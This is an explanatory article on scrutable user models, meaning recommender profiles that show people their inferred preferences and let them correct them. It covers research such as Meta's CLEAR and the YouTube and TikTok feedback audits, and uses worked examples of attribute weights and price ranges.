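# Scrutable user models: showing people the preferences a system has inferred and letting them correct them

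## What a scrutable user model is and why systems need correcting

A scrutable user model is a stored description of a person that the person can inspect and correct. The user model, or profile, is the information a computer system keeps about someone and uses to choose or rank things for them, such as news stories, videos or hotels. It usually includes inferred preferences, which the system draws from behaviour or other data rather than from anything the person stated. For example, if a traveller keeps opening the cheapest hotel on the list, a booking assistant can infer that price matters most to them and sort the next list accordingly. A scrutable system would show the traveller this preference, perhaps as "ranked for someone who prioritizes cost", and let them change it.

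Most research on showing people their inferred preferences concerns topics of interest in news, film and social media. Researchers have studied trade-offs much less, such as how much more someone would pay for a comfortable hotel, and findings about topics of interest may not apply to them.

### From behaviour to ranking

Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, describes two steps in how any system adapts to its users. During acquisition, the system builds a user model from what it learns or infers from information about the user. During application, it uses the model and the current situation to decide what to do. As Jameson described it, Amazon's recommendation software summarised a customer's purchases, ratings and statements about products already owned as a set of products the customer valued. It then matched that set to other products.

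Systems often make wrong inferences while building a user model, and they can do so even when the underlying data is accurate. *From Classic User Modeling to Scrutable User Modeling* (Gianforme, Miranda and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of someone who lends out an account, after which the profile describes two people as one. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes a passing interest that keeps a topic in someone's recommendations long after the interest has ended.

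In *CLEAR*, a study from Meta, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report how 393 users judged 7,261 interests that the company's software had inferred for them, like those Instagram lists on its Your Algorithm page. Users rated about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without caring about it and 29% had been passing interests, so about 70% of the rejections concerned things people had watched or once liked. Another 21% reflected no personal interest.

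Meta already filters its lists by grounding, which means checking that events in the person's own history support each inferred entry (one statement in a displayed profile). Grounding catches few mistakes of this sort, because the history does contain supporting events. The mistaken entries lack endorsement, the person's agreement that an entry describes a preference they want the system to use, which only the person can give.

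A system can also misapply a preference it has inferred correctly, and editing the profile doesn't fix that kind of error. For example, an assistant may correctly infer that a traveller cares about cost but still rank a hotel highly because it left out the resort fee.

### Kay's personalised newspaper

*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) explains the idea through an invented reader, Jane, and her electronic newspaper, Mynews. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wrote it for the magazine of ERCIM, a European research consortium. Jane's headlines that day include a politician in trouble with his wife, a new Flipper film and a Sydney Symphony Orchestra release of a prelude by Carr-Boyd. She wants to know how Mynews decided that she would like the film and the prelude, who Carr-Boyd is, and how to tell Mynews that the Flipper news pleased her. She also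 wants to know why it chose the politician story, why it did so in the middle of a national election campaign, and why it has nothing on the unemployment figures due out that day.

Kay sorts these questions by what is needed to answer them. For the film and the music, Jane needs to see the stored value of her interest and a record of how it was set. She may have rated several animal films highly, for example, or ordered some from an online service that sends data to the profile. To find out who Carr-Boyd is, she needs an explanation of the categories the profile uses. To tell the paper about Flipper, she needs control over the profile. The questions about the politician and the missing statistics probably involve the paper's selection rules as well as the profile.

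A list of Jane's interests alone would therefore leave most of her questions unanswered. Kay's group designed a profile that kept the sources of each value and the way the software had interpreted them, so that an interface could explain each value as well as show it. Gianforme and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition, under which people must be able to examine both the data and the processes that use it.

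Early document-filtering systems built user profiles from keywords, and Radlinski and colleagues note that users who could edit those profiles failed to improve their results. The researchers argued instead for short summaries in ordinary language, which users could rewrite freely and which would be the only basis for the ranking. Such recommenders now exist, and *SteerEval* (2026), a test framework by Joyce Zhou and colleagues, still gives transparency and scrutability as their main intended benefit.

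### Explaining, displaying, editing, taking effect

A company that promises "transparency" may be offering any of four features. The first is an explanation of a single recommendation, such as a note beside one hotel in the traveller's list that reads "because you liked a hostel in Lisbon". The note leaves out the system's general conclusion about the traveller, and it may not describe how the system actually chose the hotel. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) distinguishes transparency, an honest account of how the system selects items, from justification, a plausible reason that may have little to do with the algorithm. The second feature is a displayed profile, which states the general conclusion, "prioritizes cost", that affects every list the traveller will see. The third is an editing function,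 which lets the traveller delete or reword that entry. The fourth is making the edit change the next list of hotels, which has to be engineered separately.

Guo and colleagues call a layer of interests legible when people can judge from its entries whether the inferences fit them. They call recommendations steerable when accepted edits persist and measurably change what the system delivers. Steerability is therefore the degree to which later recommendations change to match an edit to the profile.

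It can be low even when every displayed entry is accurate. Balog and colleagues built a film recommender that describes a user's taste in a few sentences. One version shows only the top few sentences but ranks films with all the candidates it generated, so a user could delete a visible sentence while related hidden ones still affected the ranking.

### Why rating single items is a poor correction

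Without an editable profile, people correct a system by reacting to what it shows them. They dislike a film, hide a post or delete a video from their history. Balog and colleagues point out how many such reactions it takes to shift a general inference, and their own formula makes the problem easy to see. They score a user's taste for a tag, such as "action", as the average of that user's ratings for films with the tag:

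score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose a recommender scores a user's interest in a tag by averaging their ratings of films with that tag, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like). Someone who gave 1 to twenty action films but no longer likes them has a score of 1. One dislike lowers it only to 19/21, about 0.90, and reaching zero takes twenty dislikes. Editing the score directly changes it in one step. A recommender that gives recent behaviour more weight will adjust sooner, but the user still has to correct it by rating films one at a time.

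A reaction to one item is also ambiguous. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people shape their feeds, pressed "Not interested" because the content didn't interest them, because the post was an advertisement, or because it was poorly made. The system has to infer which reason applied, and the user can't check that inference because, as Guo and colleagues observe, item reactions don't show what lasting preference the system inferred or whether a correction persisted.

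Two audits of YouTube seem to contradict each other on how well its feedback buttons work. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, according to Engadget, and the best control, blocking a channel, prevented 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that the same button removed 88% of a topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video.

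Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues ran simulated accounts that watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then only pressed the button, repeatedly, on homepage videos from that topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it on whatever they disliked and kept using YouTube, so they may well have watched similar videos in between.

An audit of TikTok, also with simulated accounts, supports the view that persistent correction works. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) first trained accounts on cooking videos. Cooking videos then made up 30.5% of the next stretch of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an untrained account.

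The effect did not always last. In fifteen runs across cooking, fitness and sports betting, the researchers had one account stop pressing the button and start watching the topic again. In five of those runs, it then saw significantly more of the topic than an account that kept pressing. Watching again is evidence of interest, so this isn't clearly a malfunction. But someone trying to give up betting videos may want a suppression, a standing instruction to show less or none of something, that stays in force even if they give in and watch some one evening.

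People also have to find the button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% did not know YouTube had one. On TikTok, users reach it through the share menu or a long press.

Item feedback is easier than editing a profile in one respect, because users don't have to work out what the system got wrong. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) criticises existing control tools for assuming that users know which adjustment to make, when some know only that something feels off. These users can still hide a video, but a displayed profile helps them only if they recognise the entry causing the problem when they see it.

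### The case for letting people in

Kay thought the strongest reason for scrutability was that users should feel in control. People who know that software has adapted a screen to them will naturally wonder what somebody else would see and whether they are missing something. Radlinski and colleagues add that, even when a system has made no mistakes, people may want recommendations that fit their aspirations, and a history records only what they did. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* cites research finding that inspectable user models also increase trust. Trust is an awkward goal, though, because a convincing display could raise it without improving the ranking.

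Gianforme and colleagues warn that users with open profiles may lie to the system, for instance to pass for experts, or change entries just to see what happens. Unlike real corrections, which make an entry truer of the person, these false corrections remove or distort an entry that was right. Gianforme and colleagues do not think the risk justifies locking people out. That seems correct for a film list, where the person who spoils the profile is also the one who gets worse recommendations.

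Radlinski and colleagues raise a harder problem, that people's stated preferences may not match their choices. A reader who deletes "celebrity news" from their profile and then clicks on the next celebrity story has either made an inaccurate correction or described the interests they would like to have, and the click log isn't enough to determine which.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people's right to see inferences about them looks fairly secure, but their right to correct them is less certain. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which Kay cited and the GDPR replaced, already called for data to be given in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data regulators, included inferred and derived data in its draft guidance on access, according to Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance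 on GDPR right of access open for public consultation*. The draft also required access to the actual data, so a short on-screen summary probably would not satisfy it. The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), treats access as a way to verify accuracy and so make rights such as rectification easier to use. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) argues that people can invoke Article 16 of the GDPR when an inference is incorrect from their own perspective. But an inference such as "probably prioritizes cost" is harder to disprove than a misspelled address, since one expensive booking does not refute it. *Data subject rights in the era of AI* (Silva Gomes, 2025) leaves open whether rectification can protect people against incorrect inferences by AI systems.

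### Judging a display

The value of showing people the preferences a system has inferred depends on whether they notice the wrong ones, whether correcting them improves what the system gives them, and whether the improvement is worth the effort.

Precision and recall are standard measures of how well a person corrects the errors in their profile. Precision is the share of the entries they changed that were wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong entries that they changed. Somebody who deletes every entry has perfect recall, but low precision if most of the entries were right.

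Showing that a correction improved recommendations is harder than showing that it changed them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender, argues that updating a preference should noticeably affect recommendations, and finds that few offline accuracy metrics account for this. Even a noticeable change can disappoint, for example if a reader asks for less celebrity news and likes the replacement stories no better.

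Radlinski and colleagues argue that many people will correct their user models only if it takes minimal effort, and that keyword controls have often required too much. Better inference makes correction less worthwhile in one respect, because errors are rarer and each takes longer to find. At the accuracy Meta reports, a person would read about nine entries to find one that is wrong.

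## Choosing how to state an inferred preference

A recommender usually stores an inferred preference as a number or a long list of numbers. To show it to the person, a designer has to turn it into an entry, and the entry's form limits which mistakes the person can see and which they can fix. The table compares five forms.

| Form | Example entry | What a person can check | What they can edit | What it leaves out |
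|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted keywords | "jaguar 0.8, racing 0.3" | Whether each word belongs | Words and numbers | Which sense of a word the system uses, and how words combine |
| Topics from a fixed list | "Motor sport", ticked | Whether the topic interests them | Ticks, sometimes a level | Anything the list has no name for, and differences within a topic |
| Sentences built from tags | "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration" | The general taste and the exception | Whole sentences or parts of them | Moods, occasions and tastes that no tag describes |
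| Weights on attributes | "Cost 60%, quality 30%, delivery 10%" | The order of priorities and their rough proportions | The numbers | The range of prices behind the number, and firm limits such as a budget |
| Free-text summary | "I like hopeful science fiction, mostly at weekends" | Whether the description fits | Anything | How much each statement counts, and how the system reads the words |

Most of the evidence about weights comes from decision analysis, where people state their own weights. Checking a weight that software inferred is a different task and may be easier or harder.

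### Keywords and topic lists

Weighted keywords are often the closest to what the software stores, but they are hard to read. Someone who sees "jaguar 0.8" can't tell whether it refers to the car or the animal, or what would happen if they changed 0.8 to 0.5. Radlinski and colleagues add that keyword profiles tend to hold many terms at different levels of generality. A reader who has lost interest in football may have to find and delete "football", "Premier League" and "Arsenal" to stop seeing stories about it.

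A fixed list of topics removes much of the ambiguity, because a designer can word each label carefully and add a description. However, users can only swap one listed topic for another, and the topics may not match how they think about the subject. For instance, film catalogues record actors and directors, but in the transcripts Radlinski and colleagues discuss, most people rarely mentioned either when describing their taste in films.

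### Building sentences from tags

The film recommender that Balog and colleagues built in 2019 keeps a fixed vocabulary but combines its terms into sentences. The terms are tags that users of a film site had attached to films, such as "action" or "twist ending". The system estimates a person's taste for a tag as their average rating, from −1 to 1, of the films with that tag.

Single tags are often too coarse. Suppose a viewer has rated 80 films, 30 of them science fiction. They disliked 24 of the 30 (−1 each) and liked the six about space exploration (1 each). Their average for science fiction is −0.6, so a single-tag entry would read "You don't like science fiction", which is wrong about the six films they enjoyed. The system therefore also gives a weight to the pair of tags, equal to the average rating of films with both tags minus the weight of the first tag:

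pair weight = 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6

A science fiction film about space then gets −0.6 for the first tag and 1.6 for the pair, which add up to 1, the viewer's actual average for such films. The pair weight applies only within science fiction, so it doesn't raise the predicted rating for a documentary about space.

With thousands of tags there are far too many possible statements to show, and the system narrows them down in stages. It first drops any tag that applies to too few of the person's rated films, or whose average rating a statistical test can't distinguish from zero. Then it scores each remaining statement by multiplying three quantities:

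usefulness = coverage × significance × strength

Strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. Significance reduces the score of statements whose average is less than two standard errors from neutral. Coverage is the share of the person's rated films that have the tag or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. For the viewer above, science fiction has a coverage of 30/80, or 0.375, while a tag on 78 of the 80 films has 2/80, or 0.025. Coverage keeps out statements such as "You like films", which are true of nearly everything the person has watched and so can't help to rank those films. For a pair, the system adds the usefulness of the exception to that of the first tag.

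The system picks the highest-scoring statement, excludes the films that statement accounts for, rescores the remaining statements and picks again. The system is therefore unlikely to choose two tags that describe nearly the same films. Participants in the user study saw the top five statements.

Finally, templates turn the statements into sentences. They use "unless" when a second tag reverses the person's taste, "especially if" when it strengthens that taste, and "if" when the person is neutral about the first tag except where the second also applies. Each sentence ends with a film the person has rated, as in "You don't like science fiction movies, such as The Day After Tomorrow". In early trials, these examples helped people understand what a tag meant.

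In a test of the sentences, 122 crowd workers saw each one in progressively shorter versions and chose the first that was true of them. For example, someone could keep "You like action films" and drop "especially those with sword fights", which set the weight of that pair of tags to zero. Participants accepted 57% of single-tag sentences in full, but only 34% of two-tag sentences. In another 33% of two-tag sentences, they kept the first tag and rejected the second. A more specific sentence can be wrong in more ways, but this kind of editing lets people keep the part that is right.

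In about a third of cases, participants agreed about the example film but rejected the generalisation the system had drawn from it. They couldn't supply a better one because the form let them remove parts of a sentence but not write new ones.

### Free-text summaries

The summaries that Radlinski and colleagues proposed use ordinary language, which can separate "hate" from "don't like", attach conditions to a preference and describe tastes that no one has made a tag for. Users with no history could start by writing a few sentences about themselves. People could also keep a summary of their interests and decide which services to share it with.

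The researchers illustrate the idea with an invented viewer who liked six films, including *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek*, and disliked three, including *Saving Private Ryan*. According to the generated summary, the viewer likes science fiction, prison films and dramas about unusual personalities, and dislikes romantic comedies, complicated films and films about the Second World War. Some of these look like guesses from a single title. The viewer rewrites the summary to allow "more refined" romantic comedies and rule out violence unless the cinematography is very good. They also limit science fiction to positive stories, especially at the end of the week, and add that they like Pixar films but have seen them all. The recommendations change from titles such as *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile* to *Roman Holiday*, *Arrival* and *The Iron Giant*.

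Few of these edits would fit on a topic list. But the example is only a sketch of what should happen. The researchers ran just a small feasibility study to see whether a language model could do part of it. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that was trained only to predict the next piece of text, with no training in recommendation. Their prompt contained three short descriptions of film tastes, each followed by three suitable films and a reason for choosing each film. They added a new description at the end and let the model continue the pattern.

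For "space exploration movies that are funny", LaMDA recommended *Guardians of the Galaxy*, *The Martian*, *Spaceballs* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It also gave reasons for its recommendations, and some of its reasons for a request about animated fight scenes mentioned the fights. But it recommended *Se7en* to someone who wanted the murderer involved from the beginning, giving the false reason that the film reveals its killer at the start.

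The study shows that in 2022 a general language model could turn a phrase into plausible film titles, but it tested little of the larger proposal. Each of the three test descriptions concerned one narrow wish, whereas a profile has to cover everything a person likes. LaMDA didn't write a summary from anyone's history, and no user edited one to see whether the recommendations changed to match. The researchers also noticed a bias towards films popular in the United States.

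Generating the text is now the easy part of stating an inferred preference. In *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025), two language models wrote profiles of 1,000 scientists from the titles and abstracts of their papers. The profiles averaged 117 words overall, 83 with a three-sentence limit and 150 without a limit.

Fluent summaries can hide mistakes. One profile describes an astrophysicist who studies black holes and also works on quantum Hall effects and "pseudo-bosonic operator theory", and explains the mixture as a "broader interest" in both fields. But the dataset appears to identify authors by name, so the profile could equally describe one person or two people with the same name. The odd pairing would stand out in a list of topics because there would be no explanation to make it seem plausible.

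A prose profile also doesn't show how much each interest counts. The astrophysicist can see that quantum Hall effects are in the profile, but not whether they will account for one recommended paper in fifty or one in three. Arustashvili and Balog cite a music study that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommending. A person's agreement with a profile is therefore poor evidence that it will lead to good recommendations.

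Radlinski and colleagues also note that a person and the system may interpret the same word differently. Two viewers who both ask for "funny" films may want very different ones. Many people also struggle to describe their tastes beyond general terms such as "I like sci-fi". The researchers suggest letting users choose and edit ready-made phrases, which gives them somewhat less freedom but takes less work and makes the wording more precise.

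### Three laptops and a threshold

A profile can list topics and tastes independently, since liking jazz doesn't require anyone to give up football, but priorities involve trade-offs. An entry about cost, for example, describes how much of something else a person would give up to save money. These trade-offs are usually expressed as weights that add up to one.

Suppose a shopping assistant scores three laptops from 0 to 1 on cheapness, quality and delivery speed. It has inferred that a user gives these attributes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Laptop A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so its weighted total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71, the highest of the three.

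| Laptop | Cheapness | Quality | Delivery | Total with cost at 0.6 | Total with cost at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The user thinks the assistant has overstated how thrifty they are and cuts the weight on cost to 0.2. The assistant splits the remaining 0.8 between quality and delivery in the old ratio of three to one, giving 0.6 and 0.2. This reverses the ranking, and C is now first.

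The weights alone don't show how large a change it takes to alter the ranking. If w is the weight on cost and the other two keep their ratio, the totals are:

A = 0.425 + 0.475w

B = 0.675 − 0.075w

C = 0.875 − 0.575w

Laptops A and B tie when the weight on cost, w, is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, and B and C tie when w is 0.2/0.5, or 0.40. A therefore ranks first when w is above about 0.45, B when it is between 0.40 and about 0.45, and C when it is below 0.40. A label could read: "Cost counts for 60% in this ranking. Laptop A stays first unless cost counts for less than about 45%."

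The threshold helps users decide whether a correction is worth making. Someone who would put cost at 50% can leave the entry alone if they only want today's best laptop, because A leads either way. Without the threshold, they might move the slider from 60% to 50%, see the same order and conclude that the control is broken. The threshold also helps the designer choose the control. A slider that moves in steps of ten points would never put B alone in first place, since B and C tie at exactly 40% and A leads at 50%. However, finer steps can slow people down. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) describes a study in which people using finer rating scales took longer and rated fewer items.

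The 45% figure depends on what happens to the weight taken off cost. If the user wants all of it added to delivery, with quality fixed at 0.3, the three laptops tie at a cost weight of 0.40 and B never leads on its own. The figure also depends on which laptops are in stock, so the assistant would have to recalculate it for every list.

Decision analysts call this kind of calculation sensitivity analysis. The British government's guide for officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated in 2024), works through an example with four options and four criteria. When the largest weight rises from 50% to 60% and two others fall by five percentage points each, the leading option's score drops from 85 to 82.5 and its rival's rises from 78.5 to 83, putting the rival ahead. The guide treats this change in ranking as a reason to discuss further which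 trade-offs matter most.

### Why "prioritizes cost" needs a price range

Even "cost 60%" has no definite meaning until the user knows which prices earn a cheapness score of 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant gives 1 to a $500 laptop and 0 to a $1,500 one. On that scale, A costs $600, B $900 and C $1,200. Now the shop adds a $2,500 model, and the software adjusts the scale so that $2,500 scores 0. The cheapness scores of A, B and C become 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. With the weights still at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B now comes first with 0.75, and A and C tie at 0.74, even though the user's preferences and the three laptops' prices haven't changed.

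The ranking changed because a weight applies to the whole distance from the worst score to the best. The weight of 0.6 was the value of saving $1,000 on the first scale but is the value of saving $2,000 on the second, so each dollar counts for half as much. To express the original preference on the wider scale, the assistant would have to raise the weight on cost to 0.75 and reduce the other two to about 0.19 and 0.06. In general, the greater the range of outcomes on an attribute, the greater its weight has to be (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993).

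This is why the British guide tells officials never to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car would rightly call safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should get a low weight. The guide recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare the gaps between the worst and best options on different criteria, and weight each criterion by how much its gap matters to them.

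People don't make this adjustment well unaided. Von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that participants changed their weights by less than the theory requires. The size of the shortfall depends on how people are asked for their weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Fischer's participants scored 0.12 when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they judged explicit trade-offs.

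Monat illustrates the problem with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among three cars at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins, even though the most expensive is better on mileage, performance and style and costs only $200 more. The cheapest still wins if the buyer lowers the weight on price to about 0.51, the adjustment that Fischer's swing-weighting score implies.

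Monat leaves people's sense of importance alone and changes the scale. The buyer names a terrible price and an excellent one, say $20,000 and $12,000, and the three cars then score almost the same on price. In a trial with 42 people at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, this method always put the best car first. Swing weighting did so for 98%. The methods differed more on the other two cars, where swing weighting led 14% to rank the worst car above the middle one. Monat designed the trial around nearly equal prices, where the conventional method is weakest, so it isn't a general comparison.

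For a stored profile, though, the argument for a fixed scale is strong. An entry that reads "cost 60%" should mean the same in March and in June, and it can't if the scale changes with the range of prices in stock. The entry could include the ends of the scale, as in "cost 60%, comparing prices from $500 to $1,500".

An entry could also state the trade-off instead of the weights. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. On the $500 to $1,500 scale, the original weights imply that B's better quality and faster delivery are worth about $170 more than A's. The label could read: "We assumed you would pay up to $170 extra for B's quality and delivery. B costs $300 extra." Most shoppers can judge that without knowing what a weight is, and the threshold is now the $300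 price difference.

Stating the preference in money also shows that the user's earlier correction was larger than it sounds. Cutting the weight on cost from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the implied value of B's advantages over A from about $170 to $1,000. A user who only wanted a somewhat better laptop may not have meant that, and a slider marked in percentages would not show it.

### Reacting to examples

Critiquing interfaces let people express a trade-off without numbers. The system shows a specific product, and the user responds with something like "similar to this, but lighter". Pu and Chen (2008) survey this work in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* and argue that starting from examples helps because people often don't know what they want until they see an option that lacks it. A traveller may not think to mention connecting airports until the system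 offers a change of planes at one they dislike.

Preferences also change during a search. In one study Pu and Chen cite, every user revised at least one initial preference before finding a product, usually because no product satisfied all their preferences. An entry that was accurate when the shopper arrived may therefore be out of date by the time they choose. When no product fits, the survey recommends showing products that come close and explaining the compromise, since a message that nothing matches doesn't tell users which preference to relax.

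The experiments suggest that people choose better when they can see what they would be giving up. In one, 28 participants picked a product and then used a tool to compare it with alternatives that were better in some respects and worse in others. The accuracy of their decisions rose by up to 57%. In another, 36 participants tried two interfaces. One suggested ready-made critiques, such as "different manufacturer, lower resolution and cheaper", and the other let people compose their own. Participants chose more accurately, with less mental effort and more confidence in the result, when they composed their own critiques. These studies were small, and the participants were working out their own preferences while shopping, so none had to find an error in a profile that software had written.

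Some critiquing systems keep no profile and treat the product on screen as a stand-in for what the user wants. Others, such as the travel planner SmartClient, add each critique to a list of preferences that the user can see and revise at any time.

Pu and Chen also warn against confusing a goal with one way of reaching it. A buyer who wants luggage space and settles on a minivan may never look at a station wagon. A system that infers preferences can make the same mistake, because a history full of minivans is better evidence for "prefers minivans" than for "needs luggage space". The entry about space would be more useful to the buyer, but the system has to guess at it, so the buyer's endorsement is especially important.

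In the laptop example, a critique could correct the weight more precisely than the slider could. If the assistant shows all three laptops and the user says they would take B, the weight on cost must be between 0.40 and about 0.45, provided that quality still matters three times as much as delivery. The assistant can't confirm that ratio from the choice, so it would still need to show the user the new entry.

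## Deciding which inferences to show

A system that infers preferences usually infers more than anyone would want to read, and some are wrong, so it has to choose which ones to show. Meta's CLEAR, the software behind the interests on Instagram's Your Algorithm page, makes this choice in separate stages to avoid showing an inference merely because a language model phrased it well.

### How CLEAR builds a profile

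CLEAR starts with a limited sample of the person's recent activity, chosen to cover many topics rather than just the latest events, so a weekend of football clips doesn't crowd out everything else. It groups related events, and a language model then proposes interests ranging from broad headings to specific phrases.

Guo and colleagues trained a small model for this step and scored it against lists of interests that users had confirmed and completed. About 81% of its first ten suggestions matched the user's list, up from 57% for the previous model. But those ten covered only 29% of the list, which suggests that a typical list had nearly 30 interests. A ten-entry display would omit most of them even if every entry were right. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the first ten suggestions but clearly better on the complete profile, so the best model depends partly on how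 many interests the system shows.

CLEAR then searches the person's history in two ways for evidence of each proposed interest. One search compares the content of posts with the phrase for the interest, and the other relies on which posts the same people tend to engage with. CLEAR drops an interest if the two searches together find too few supporting events.

The system can also use the supporting events to find duplicates. If the same videos support both "sourdough" and "home baking", the two entries probably describe one interest for this user, although another user might follow them separately. The system can then order the remaining entries partly by the type and recency of their supporting events.

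A policy filter removes phrases that Meta doesn't want in a profile. CLEAR merges new interests into the existing profile instead of rewriting it each time. In a comparison with 1,000 users per condition, merging gave slightly better precision (65.0% against 63.8%) and recall (11.4% against 11.0%). Inferred interests can expire as the events supporting them age.

### How much evidence to require

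Requiring more supporting events makes the profile more precise but less complete. Guo and colleagues measured this against a reference list of each user's interests. The table's last two columns convert their percentages into numbers of entries for a user with 100 interests on that list, assuming each correct entry matches a different interest.

| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall | Right entries kept | Wrong entries kept |
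|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 46 | 20 |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% | 42 | 14 |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 29 | 8 |

Requiring one event removes about six wrong entries and five right ones. Raising the requirement to three removes another six wrong entries, but also 13 right ones. Meta chose three because it prioritizes precision in what people see. On these figures, three is better than one only if showing a wrong entry does at least twice as much harm as leaving out a right one. It might, since users can add a missing interest themselves, but they have to think of it first.

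A language model wrote the reference lists, so the figures measure agreement between two programs and can't be compared with users' accuracy ratings. Events are also matched to interests imperfectly. Another language model, which agreed with human labels on at least 93% of 137 test pairs, judged 77.2% of the matched events relevant. An entry with three supporting events therefore has, on average, a little over two that are relevant.

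Counting events works for topics because watching one cooking video is some evidence of an interest in cooking. Priorities such as "prioritizes cost" need evidence of trade-offs. If a traveller booked the cheapest hotel three times, and each time it was also the closest to the station, those bookings don't show whether price or location mattered to the traveller. The system needs to find bookings where the traveller gave something up to save money, which requires recording the options the traveller turned down.

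### Supported by the history, endorsed by the person

In Meta's user review, people judged about 88.5% of the displayed entries accurate. Each person rated about 18 entries on average and rejected two. Most rejected entries reflected things people had watched but didn't care about, or had liked only for a while.

A stricter evidence requirement would do little about these entries, because a person's history can support an entry that the person doesn't endorse. Someone who keeps watching clips of a politician they can't stand produces plenty of supporting events, and so does someone who spent a month planning a wedding that is now over.

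The review covered only entries that passed every filter and ranked high enough to appear, so we can't use it to estimate how many correct entries were missing or how accurate the lower-ranked ones were.

*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models infer interests that a user's history supports. Each model reads a record of likes, long views and skips, then names interests and cites the items behind each one. A second language model discards irrelevant citations. An interest passes if the remaining citations include two explicit signs of liking (such as likes or saves), three implicit ones (such as long views), or one explicit and two implicit. An interest can still pass if the citations also include a few skips or dislikes.

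The benchmark groups interests into 325 categories, so "LeBron James", "NBA Draft Picks" and "Lakers Trade Rumors" all count as basketball. Precision is roughly the share of a model's categories that pass the evidence test, and recall compares those categories with all the passing categories that any tested model found. A separate score measures specificity. A judge sees an entry and 50 items, and has to pick out the few that led to the entry. A broad entry such as "Entertainment" would fail this test, although it would easily pass the evidence test.

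All eleven models had higher precision than recall on the benchmark's main dataset, which consists of artificial users assembled from the histories of real people with similar interests. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precision, at 82.4%, and a recall of 43.9%. Missing interests was therefore a bigger problem than inventing them, although several models also proposed many interests without enough evidence. Longer histories helped. Given 200 events at a time instead of 50, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B proposed 49 interests instead of 109 and covered more of the supported categories. Stronger models released since then may count evidence better.

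A good score on this test means that the history supports the entries, but the standard for support is fairly loose. Comments and shares count as explicit signs of liking, so an angry comment helps an interest pass.

To compare support with what people say about themselves, the researchers also ran eight of the models on the histories of 593 real users who had stated their interests in a survey. Depending on the model, 43% to 62% of the inferred interests matched the stated ones. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, was much more precise than GPT-OSS-120B on the evidence test (50.0% versus 31.6%), but its inferences matched users' stated interests at about the same rate (59.5% versus 59%).

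Fostiropoulos and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between their scores' ranking of the eight models and the survey's. Models that do well on one measure therefore tend to do well on the other, but the correlation doesn't measure how likely a particular person is to accept a particular supported entry. The survey match is much lower than the 88.5% in Meta's review, probably in part because people recognise more interests on a screen than they can list from memory.

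Grounding is still worth doing first, because it removes some bad entries without taking up anyone's time. Where grounding can't settle whether an entry is right, the system can state only what the history supports and ask the user whether they endorse the preference, as in "You've watched a lot of wedding videos lately. Keep showing them?"

### Sensitive inferences

Some well-supported inferences are still awkward to show. An entry reading "fertility treatment" might upset the person it describes, or expose them to anyone else looking at the screen. If the system hides the entry but keeps using it, the person can't correct it.

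CLEAR labels each phrase for sensitivity once and applies the label to every user. This takes little effort and doesn't require sharing anyone's history, but it ignores each user's circumstances. For example, "baby names" is harmless to most people but painful to someone who has just had a miscarriage.

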